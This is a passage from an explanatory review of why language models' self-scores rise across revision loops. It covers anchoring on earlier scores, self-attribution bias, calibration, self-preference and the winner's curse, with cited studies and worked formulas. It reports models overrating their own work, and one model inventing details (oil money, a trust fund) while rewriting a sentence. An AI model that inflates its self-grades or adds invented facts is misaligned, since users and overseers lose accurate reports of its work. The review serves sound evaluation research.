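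In a second study, with 90 texts by AI models, one of the filenames Popov used ended in "_v2", a very slight hint that the text was a revision. Popov shows the scores for that filename in a chart but reports no separate estimate of its effect.

The demand account's first prediction, that an unchanged text scores higher when someone calls it a revision, has little support so far. But it hasn't been fairly tested, because the judges at Infobip hadn't written the answers they graded and nobody had asked for an improvement.

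### A low score as a cue

The earlier score may have led the judges to expect weak work. A judge that sees "attempt 3" next to a 1.2 can tell that the work has already received a failing mark, perhaps more than once. The word "revision" suggests improvement, but scores fell, so the failing mark seems to have had more influence.

A demand effect could produce this fall, because it should lower scores when the context implies poor work, whereas a simple habit of giving later versions higher scores could not. But ordinary anchoring should also lower scores here, since the invented scores were lower than most of the scores the judges gave on their own.

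Checking whether the exact number matters can help separate these explanations. If the earlier score pulls the new one towards it, a 1 should lower the grade more than a 3.9 does. If it only signals failure, any failing mark should have the same effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, GPT-4.1 graded two texts with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, and the results for each text fit a different explanation. For the piece of creative writing, all four numbers had practically the same effect. For a summary about relativity, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27 points.

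The figures for the summary fit fairly well with the idea that an earlier score simply pulls the new grade toward it. GPT-4.1 gave the summary 4.25 when it saw no earlier score. If the relationship is a straight line, an earlier score of about 4.1, close to the judge's own grade, would have left that grade unchanged.

When GPT-4.1 was instructed to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers, the exact value of the earlier score no longer mattered. But the model still scored the summary 0.46 points lower when the prompt included an earlier attempt than when it didn't, about the same drop as without the instruction. Telling the model to work through the criteria one by one increased the drop to 0.63 points and almost doubled the pull of each extra point in the earlier score, to 0.51.

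In a scored revision loop, a simple pull would make progress look smaller than it is. Let P be the earlier score, F the score that the new version would get from a fresh grader, and k the strength of the pull. Then

S₂ = (1 − k)F + kP

S₂ − P = (1 − k)(F − P)

If k is 0.27 and the librarian's rewrite deserves a 9 after a first score of 7, the model will give it about 8.5. If the rewrite deserves another 7, it will get a 7. This kind of anchoring can shrink a rise but can't create one, so it doesn't explain why scores climb in a chat that shows the old numbers. However, the 0.27 comes from one judge and one summary, and the experiment never used an earlier score above the pass mark. The librarian's 7 might well be above it.

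An earlier score can also affect a grader's reasons. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had three models review 98 health research papers, suggesting each score from 1 to 4 in turn for every paper. The final score matched the suggestion in 31.9% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if a model ignored the suggestions. The models therefore did not often copy the suggestion outright, but the correlation between suggested and final scores was 0.32.

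The written reviews also changed. When an accurate suggestion corrected a score that had been too low, the review typically put more weight on the paper's strengths. Someone who read only the finished review would find reasons for the score but no sign that the suggestion had influenced those reasons.

Accurate suggestions also helped, raising the largest model's agreement with the human scores from 63.9% to 84.4%. But in a revision loop, the earlier score applies to the earlier version, so even an accurate one is out of date once the text improves.

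### Work in the model's own turn

In an ordinary chat, a model's drafts appear in its own messages, so nobody needs to say who wrote them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this placement changes how models rate patches, which are small changes to a program's code. The models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how correct they were. The projects' tests showed which patches worked.

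In the neutral condition, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In another condition, it appeared as the model's previous message, and the user asked for a rating. In the last, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

Khullar and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 in the neutral condition, 0.92 when the patch was the model's previous message and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. At those rates, the model would misrank about 1 in 100 such pairs in a new conversation and 11 in 100 in a single reply. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave these ratings.

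The model's ratings of its own broken patches rose more than its ratings of its working patches, perhaps because the working patches' ratings had less room to rise.

The position of the patch mattered mainly when the model had written it. When the patch in the assistant's message came from a different model, the bias often disappeared, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. Telling a model who wrote a patch also made little difference. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt credited the model itself, another model or nobody. That comparison used patches with security flaws and asked about risk, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings of correctness.

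Khullar and colleagues think a plain statement of authorship has so little effect because the model must in some way recognise its own answer, and a sentence in the prompt can't make it do so. Another possibility is that the model is continuing a conversation in which it has just offered a patch, and people seldom offer a patch and then call it broken. Telling the model "you wrote this" doesn't put it in that position. But this second explanation can't be complete, because it should apply equally to another model's patch in the same place.

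Stated authorship does affect scores in some settings. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models choose 20 items for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated these selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the models wrote no prose, they could not recognise their own style. Selections of matched quality scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled "your own selection" than when credited to another language model.

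Most of that gap came from judges giving lower scores to work labeled as another model's. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with no label, and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28. A revision loop normally involves only the first effect, which falls within the half-point range in the tests by Khullar and colleagues.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with full research proposals, the results were less uniform. Compared with the "other" label, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and also raised scores for novelty and excitement, but it lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12 points.

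Self-attribution bias explains generous self-scores better than it explains rising ones. In a single chat, both drafts appear in the model's own messages, so the bias should inflate both grades, and it should inflate the first more if the first draft is worse. If a model overrates a bad draft by two points and a good rewrite by half a point, its scores will show 1.5 points less improvement than there was.

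The bias could create a false rise if the grading conditions changed between drafts. For example, someone might have the model grade the first draft in a new conversation, then ask for a rewrite and its grade in one message. Only the second score would include the bias.

### Fresh grades for real rewrites

Researchers have also had models grade real rewrites without the history that might raise their scores.

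Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, repeated the self-refinement experiment of Madaan and colleagues on several tasks, using the same model to refine the outputs and score them. For dialogue replies and acronyms, the scores did not rise steadily and often fell after a refinement. They also had the model choose between earlier and later versions.

| Task | How often the model preferred the refined version |
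|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 58.7% |
| Including a list of concepts | 54.7% |
| Making code readable | 53.3% |
| Writing dialogue replies | 52.4% |
| Inventing acronyms | 46.5% |

Asking a model to improve its work evidently doesn't guarantee a higher self-score. But a preference close to 50% could mean either that the rewrites were no better or that the model couldn't tell. The second possibility is plausible because Jiang and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model and task in their main experiments, and a model's choice among its own answers reliably beat a random choice in only two of them.

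Some rewrites also did little more than exaggerate one feature. In the sentiment task, the reviews became more and more positive, and in the code task, the variable names became longer and more descriptive. A grader might raise the score for the first change of this kind but not for the fourth, even though the instruction to improve the text was the same each time.

Self-scores fell even more clearly in an informal test with newer models. A programmer took sentences from book reviews in a literary magazine and had each model rate them from 1 to 100. The model then changed exactly three words in each sentence to make it better and rated the result with the same prompt, which did not mention a revision or an earlier score.

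GPT-5 did worst by a wide margin. In two of the three examples that the programmer published, it gave its own edit four points less than the original. In the third, it gave its edit 44 points more, for a change that did little except replace "pause" with "doubt". Such a large jump for such a small edit suggests that single ratings are noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its own edits 0, 10 and 20 points more than the originals in its three examples.

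In an earlier round, the models could rewrite the sentences freely. Claude Sonnet 4 made the boldest changes, and its ratings rose the most. One original sentence said only that a character lived in Oklahoma City and came from a wealthy background. The rewrite gave him a trust fund and turned the family wealth into oil money. The ratings rose because of the new text rather than a label, but the added details were invented.

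Scores given without a label can also rise after people revise their own work. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) compares first drafts of research papers with their final versions, using judges from two model families. The larger model in each family, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B, scored the final versions significantly higher when the authors' names were removed. When the names were included, they had an opposite effect on the scores, which hid the difference.

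The judges hadn't written the papers or asked for the revisions, so the scores can't have risen because they favored their own work or had requested improvements. Researchers also revised the substantive sections more than the framing, so the changes were more than cosmetic. It's plausible that the scores rose because the papers got better, though smoother wording could also have helped.

### A second look in a new session

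A new session might also make a model better at finding faults. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026, not the Song who led the work on the generation-verification gap) tested this. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were deliberately added to each. The same model then reviewed them three times under each of four conditions.

The table gives the average number of faults reported per piece, how many were real, and the F1 score. F1 combines the share of reported faults that were real with the share of planted errors found.

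| Type of review | Faults reported | Real faults | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished piece only | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper claimed that reviewing in a new session with only the finished piece beat all three alternatives. The corrected second version withdraws most of that claim. It excludes one run of first reviews from the same session because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Without that run, the lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26), but the lead over a second review in the same session remains statistically significant (p = 0.004).

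A difference in language complicates even that result. The reviews in the original session were in Korean, while those in new sessions were in English. The program that matched reported faults to planted ones compared both sets of reviews with descriptions in Korean, which may have counted against the English reviews. Song therefore can't say which way the difference affected the results.

The second review in the same session reported about as many faults as the first, but fewer of them were real. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4-Turbo to report serious problems led it to change some correct answers to wrong ones. A model that grades by counting faults, as in the translation study by Xu and colleagues, could give the same score after such a review and still try to fix things that were never wrong in the next rewrite.

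## How well self-scores separate good work from bad

Grading in a fresh session doesn't help if the model can't distinguish good work from bad. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on single answers to questions with a known solution, by comparing how confident a model is with how often it is right. Their results are very informative about individual self-scores, but less so about revisions.

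### Calibration error, AUROC and five revisions

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether confidence is at the right level. The researcher sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. With n_b answers in group b and N in total,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC for code patches. It measures discrimination, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5 on average.

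In an invented example, a model answers five questions, gives its confidence in each answer, then revises the answers and gives its confidence again.

| Question | Draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96%, right | 98%, right |
| B | 94%, right | 96%, right |
| C | 89%, right | 91%, wrong |
| D | 80%, wrong | 82%, wrong |
| E | 76%, wrong | 78%, wrong |

The five most confident answers have an average confidence of 95%, and four of them (80%) are right, a gap of 15 points. The other five average 81%, but only one (20%) is right, a gap of 61 points. The ECE is therefore (0.15 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.38, which is very poor. The AUROC is excellent, at 0.96, because the right answer has the higher confidence in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

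The model's confidence rose by two points after every revision, even though no revision corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake. The misranked pair, the two answers to question C, is the only one of the 25 pairs that compares a draft with its own rewrite. The model's AUROC is high because its confidence scores separate easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help in a revision loop, where the question stays the same.

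Shifting every score by the same amount wouldn't make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting 38 points from every confidence would reduce the ECE to 0.23 but leave the ranking unchanged. Half of the ten answers are right, so a model that gave them all 50% would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### Asking a model whether it is right

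In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models estimate the probability that their own answers were true. The estimates were informative and became better calibrated when the prompt included more worked examples.

In March 2026, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested a method that needs no examples. After a model answers, the prompt asks whether the answer is correct and allows only "Yes" or "No". The researchers then look at the probabilities the model assigns to those two words:

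confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

They used this method for school mathematics and for trivia, with and without retrieved documents. In four other tasks, the model chose from a fixed list, such as news categories or sentence endings, and its confidence was the relative probability of its choice. The five models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families and had 4 to 30 billion parameters.

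Average AUROC ranged from 0.749 to 0.810, meaning a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 75% to 81% of the time. Calibration was worse, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.111 and 0.256. Confidence was usually close to 0 or 1. On trivia, only about 6% of the smaller Qwen3 model's answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. A score like this works almost like a pass or fail mark, so a modest improvement to an answer may not change it, while a trivial edit near the threshold could move it from near 0 to near 1 or back.

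GLM-4 was well calibrated on tasks where it chose from a list, with an ECE of at most 0.086 on each. When it judged its own free-form answers, its ECE was between 0.137 and 0.315, so good calibration on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee it on another.

Xie and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, and a small calculation shows why it could have this effect. Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of answer are right, and let q be the probability that the model gives to "Yes". Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example text, penalises it on average by

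−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This penalty is lowest when q is 0.7, the calibrated value. If reinforcement learning instead gives one point for each correct verdict, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest when q is 1, so the model does best by always answering "Yes". Even the reward that Shao and colleagues used to train honest self-scores has this property. If a proof might deserve either of two grades, the model does best by giving itself the likelier grade rather than a score in between.

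To test the explanation, Xie and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model further in three ways on the same data. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After more reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
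| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error by almost four-fifths and also improved the ranking. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the model might be less well calibrated on an unfamiliar task. The experiment also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the original problem, because the released model had already gone through it and there was no earlier version for comparison. More reinforcement learning even lowered the calibration error slightly. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, since an overconfident model looks better calibrated when more of its answers are right.

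Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful. When the released model looked up documents only for the 25% of trivia questions on which its confidence was below 0.1, its accuracy rose by 9.1 points. That is about half the 17.8-point gain from looking up documents for every question.

### Hard questions and bad answers

The trivia results seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found that filtering even a large model's trivia answers barely raised its accuracy. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, had an AUROC of 0.829 on trivia without documents.

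Both can be true, because AUROC here compares answers to different questions, while Song and colleagues had models filter many answers to the same question. A model may correctly give low scores to its answers about a minor Victorian novelist and still be unable to pick the best of its guesses about his birthplace. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differed, but Jiang and colleagues also found that models rarely choose well among their own answers.

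Knowing that a question was hard can help a user decide whether to check the answer. But to help a user compare a draft with its rewrite, the model must tell two answers to the same question apart, and the evidence that models can do this is much weaker.

### When the rules are explicit

Code that must follow stated rules should be fairly easy to grade, since a rule such as "do not use inline styles" takes little judgment to check. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models programming tasks with six rules each. A program and an auditing agent then both checked the code. The agent ran Claude Opus and was the last stage in a three-stage pipeline.

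The auditor judged that the code satisfied 96.3% of the rules, while the program found 95.0%. When they disagreed, the auditor was more lenient 29 times and stricter 11 times. Tang concludes that models systematically overestimate how well code follows the rules.

The overestimate is small and may not exist. Tang found errors in the checking program, and correcting them reduced failures from 73 to 47 out of 1,482 checks. The program's 95.0% is close to the uncorrected figure. The corrected figure is 96.8%, slightly higher than the auditor's, so some of the "lenient" verdicts were probably right. Tang discarded an earlier, larger gap, which came from a run in which 18 supposedly separate files were identical.

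When almost everything passes, overall rates are also a poor test of whether an auditor can tell good code from bad. An auditor that approved all the code without reading it would have overstated compliance by only about three points. Nearly all the failures involved rules that Tang had chosen because they went against the models' habits. In one web-design task, 19 of 21 programs broke the rule against inline styles, and a useful auditor would catch them.

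### Judging research proposals

Programs can't check most writing, so researchers have to use human judgment as the outside measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

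The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. No other model was clearly better than chance, including Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals. But Opus 4.6 had also helped filter them, so it may already have removed the ones it could recognise as weak.

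Before discussion, the experts agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, so any one researcher's preference is not a reliable measure of a proposal's true quality. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the difference seemed clear. A draft and its rewrite will often be closer in quality than those pairs.

Some of the models' errors could especially affect how they score revisions. The models were less accurate when both proposals answered the same prompt, because they gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, although this comparison had only 18 pairs. A grader with the same weakness could reward a rewrite for responding to the user's request even if the result was no better. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated preferences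 by up to 25 percentage points.

Baig and colleagues also had models score one proposal at a time, as in a scored revision loop, and used the scores to infer which proposals the models preferred. Fable 5 got 58% right with the most reasoning and 46% with the least. More reasoning helped Fable 5 in both formats but did not help the other models.

### Is a model's preference for its own work deserved?

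Models often rate their own answers above those of other models. This could be a bias, but a strong model should rate its own answers higher if they are better.

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models' preference for their own news summaries correlated with their ability to recognise them. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggested familiarity as a simpler cause, with models rating text more highly when they find it predictable, whoever wrote it. Either explanation could hold even if the preferred text were no better, and it is hard to say which of two summaries is better.

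Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested models on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote each answer. Each of the eleven saw every pair in both orders.

If exactly one of two answers is right, researchers can use ground truth to tell whether a model's preference for its own answer is justified by quality. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in such a pair, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

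These figures are compatible because the model was usually right. If a judge always chose its own answer, and that answer was right in 95 of 100 such pairs, its preference would be legitimate 95% of the time even though it exercised no judgment. So a strong model's high ratings of its own work can be correct on average and still give almost no indication of when the work is bad. Chen and colleagues found that having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this problem.

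A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't understand the question, in which case it might just as readily choose someone else's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. If s is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the same competitor, then

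excess self-preference = s(own worse answer) − s(another model's worse answer)

Qwen2.5 models' results on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, show how much this correction matters. Three other models decided by majority vote which answer was worse.

| Parameters, in billions | Probability of voting for own worse answer | Excess self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
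| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model was only guessing, which made it look the most biased before the correction. The largest model voted for its own worse answers less than half as often, but more than half of those votes were excess self-preference. Across all their reproductions of earlier experiments, Roytburg and colleagues found that about half of the results remained statistically significant. They found only limited evidence that reasoning before the verdict reduces the corrected bias, so Chen and colleagues' remedy may mostly make judges more competent.

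If familiarity is the cause, the correction may remove too much. Models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes in similar words, so another model's wrong answer may be nearly as familiar to the judge as its own. Subtracting the votes for that answer would then remove part of the familiarity effect.

If the librarian pastes in her own notice and the model rewrites it, the model's preference for its own text could raise the second score, because only the rewrite is the model's work. If the model wrote both versions, that preference should affect both scores about equally. It would produce a rise only if the rewrite were more typical of the model's style than the draft was.

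### Trusting one score or the change between two

Noise is another reason for trusting a change in score less than a single score. Let r be the share of the variation in scores across tasks that is not noise, and c the correlation between first and second scores. If both rounds have the same spread and independent noise, the share of the variation in the changes that is not noise is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

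If single scores have a reliability (r) of 0.9 and the scores before and after revision have a correlation (c) of 0.8, the change in score has a reliability of only 0.5, which means half of its variance is noise. The correlation will be high whenever scores depend more on the task than on the version. The half that isn't noise may come from the context instead of the quality of the work.

The results of Xie and colleagues justify treating a single low self-score as a warning on short questions with definite answers. But a 9 out of 10 can't be read as a 90% chance of being right unless someone has checked the model's scores against outcomes on similar tasks. Their results also concern probabilities inside the model, which may differ from a grade it writes in a chat. For open-ended work, the results of Baig and colleagues give little reason to trust even one score. Khullar and colleagues found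 that a model ranks patches less well when they appear as its own work in the conversation.

No finding here justifies treating a two-point rise in a chat as two points of improvement. The best support for trusting even the direction of a change comes from tasks with conditions that a model can check. On logical formulas, for example, the models tested by Stav and colleagues corrected far more answers than they spoiled, but they only chose whether to change an answer and gave no scores. The document-search system of Xie and colleagues did compare two self-scores, keeping whichever answer had the higher confidence after a search. But the second answer drew on new documents, and the reported accuracy gains combine the effect of the documents with that of the choice.

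The librarian would do better to ask whether each notice gives the closure dates and says where to return books. Both she and a model can check the two versions for those details.

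## How much of the rise comes from keeping the highest score

Suppose the librarian instead gets six versions of the notice, has the model grade each one and keeps the one with the highest grade. Her best score so far will usually rise even if the six notices are equally good and nothing in the conversation influences the grader. The grades contain noise, and the version she keeps was probably graded too high by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

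### Six versions of the same quality

In this invented example, every version deserves a 7, and each grade has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The first two rows show one possible run, and the last row shows the average over many runs.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 7.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Best so far | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
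| Best so far, average run | 7.00 | 7.45 | 7.68 | 7.82 | 7.93 | 8.01 |

By the sixth version, the average best score is a full point higher than at the start, though no notice is better than any other. The calculation multiplies the noise by the expected highest of six draws from a standard normal curve, which is 1.27:

7 + 0.8 × 1.27 ≈ 8.0

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these multipliers from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The multipliers grow ever more slowly, so ten versions would bring the average best score only to 8.23. Someone who saw only the last row might think the model had improved quickly and then run out of things to fix. But a best score of 9 or more would occur in only about 4% of such runs, so noise of this size doesn't easily explain a two-point rise.

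Real graders vary in how noisy they are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, which would give the librarian a false gain of about 0.76. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three models each judge three times which of two conversations was better. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Checking lists of facts is more repeatable. In *ListQA* (2026), 86% to 90% of answers got the same score in all five gradings.

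Even with the randomness in its output turned off, a model doesn't always give the same answers. In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an unchanged Qwen3-8B answered 200 mathematics problems twice with this setting. Between the two runs, 8% of its answers switched between right and wrong when the server handled many requests at once, and 2% did when it handled them one at a time.

### Grading the winner again

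If the model grades the winning notice again in a new conversation, the new grade will average 7, and the one-point gain will disappear. The old grade was the highest partly because its noise was favourable, but the new grade has fresh noise. The librarian has to replace the old grade with the new one, because the average of the two would still be about half a point too high. Regrading all six notices and picking the highest again would bring the inflation back. Averaging four independent grades for every version before choosing would halve both the noise and the inflation.

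Regrading doesn't remove consistent grading errors, such as overrating cheerful openings. Keeping the highest score favours versions that benefit from these errors, as well as versions that scored high by chance. Detecting the effect of consistent errors takes a different measure of quality.

Errors that all the versions share do not help any of them win. If the grader misreads the request and takes half a point off every notice, the winner is the same and no false gain appears. With noise of standard deviation σ, a multiplier κ and a correlation ρ between the errors of any two versions, the expected false gain is

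κσ√(1 − ρ)

For the six notices, the inflation is 1.01 points when ρ is 0, 0.72 when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. Successive drafts often share much of their wording, so the grader may misjudge them in similar ways, and the true inflation could be well below a point.

Real differences in quality also reduce the overstatement. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with equally spaced true values. When the values are equal, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, on average. When they are one standard deviation apart, the overstatement falls to 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) So keeping the highest-scoring version is a sensible way to choose, but its score is a poor estimate of its quality.

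### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this overstatement in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. The models sorted questions into 50 types (TREC), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new instructions. The loop tested these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current instruction.

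Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 held-out items not used in the selection. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and ran each version of the loop eight times. In the table, the real gain is the rise in held-out accuracy from start to finish, and the excess is the final selection-set score minus the final held-out accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
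|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores therefore overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. With 16 items, one more right answer adds 6.25 points, and an instruction can score highest because it happens to suit those items. Banking77 comes closest to the librarian's six equal notices, because with 16 items the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

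Some of the excess was there from the start, because the original instruction could also do unusually well on an easy set of items. Hu and Tang subtracted that initial gap and found that the average overstatement in the second half of the runs was 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

Selection inflation makes up more of the rise when there is less left to improve. Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction it had already refined. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. They saw the same pattern in GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts. When GEPA started from its own best prompts and used 16 items to choose among new ones, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

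### A formula for the overstatement

Hu and Tang's formula gives the average amount by which the best-scoring candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain:

E[Δ̂ − Δ] = (1 − h²)σκ_K + E[c]

Here Δ̂ is the measured gain and Δ is the true gain. K is the number of candidates, and κ_K is the multiplier from the earlier example, which is 1.27 for six candidates. σ is now the standard deviation of the candidates' scores after removing any error they share, and h² is the fraction of the variance σ² that comes from real differences in quality. The shared error, c, averages zero on a fresh selection set.

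The overstatement grows when there are more candidates, when their scores are more spread out, and when less of that spread comes from real differences in quality. The librarian's six notices did not really differ in quality, so h² is 0, σ is 0.8 and the overstatement is about one point. If their true quality had also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.8, h² would be 0.5 and σ would be 1.13. The winner would then score about 1.43 points above the average quality of the notices, and half of that would be a real advantage.

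The formula covers the best candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it. Accepting only apparent improvements increases the overstatement when most rewrites do harm, because a harmful rewrite is accepted only when noise in the comparison outweighs the harm. If a rewrite is 0.8 points worse and the comparison has noise of 0.8, the rewrite will score higher than the old version about 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

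After allowing for acceptance, Hu and Tang compared the model's estimates with the overstatement for instructions that the loops accepted in the first round. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the model's estimate was 9.0, but the errors for particular tasks were large. On Banking77, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the model's estimate was 7.0, although that comparison included only four accepted instructions.

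In later rounds with 16 items, each newly accepted instruction added 5.2 points of overstatement, compared with 9.7 in the model. This fits what Hu and Tang call lock-in, where an instruction that won partly by luck becomes hard to beat. Similarly, a notice with a lucky 9 would keep out a better notice that got a fair 8. Lock-in slows the growth of overstatement, but it may also preserve a worse version.

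### The hypotheses that failed

The best-supported prediction was that the excess would shrink with a larger selection set. It shrank by about 15 points in three of the four settings and by 10.5 points on Banking77, where the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

The other predictions were less accurate. Larger selection sets improved the TREC instructions by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one, but produced no detectable improvement on GSM8K, so more accurate scores don't guarantee better instructions. Earlier trial runs had also suggested that loops with 16 items would make the Banking77 instructions worse. In the main runs, four of the eight loops lost accuracy, and the average loss of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

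Hu and Tang also tested two more cautious rules for accepting a rewrite. One used a pilot study to estimate how much of a measured gain was likely to be real. The other chose a candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Cautious rules can block real improvements as well as false ones, and with 16 items these two ended 2.1 and 1.6 points below the simple rule on average, though neither difference was significant.

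*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) had reported better results for a cautious rule. In loops where small models had no large improvement to find, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 new prompts per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on separate test items. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The cautious rule, a strict statistical test, accepted almost no new prompts and prevented the loss. But Shawn ran each of these loops only three times, and the loss did not recur in Hu and Tang's main runs.

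### From test scores to self-scores

Hu and Tang measured task accuracy with a program that compared each answer with the correct one, rather than having a model grade itself. An instruction could not score higher just for being a revision, so the experiment is good evidence that selection can inflate scores without any demand effect. But its percentage points do not translate into grades out of ten, and most of the noise came from the choice of test items. Self-scores have other sources of error, including random variation between runs and the grader's taste in wording.

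The closest evidence on self-scores comes from a 2024 translation study by Xu, Zhu and colleagues. Self-bias rose when models simply kept whichever of several translations they scored highest. The models did not score the chosen translations again, so the rise may include stable misjudgments as well as luck.

A noisy grader may also choose badly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge whose scores correlated with the quality measure at 0.47 across all answers. When it picked the best of several answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement.

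### Which loops can it explain?

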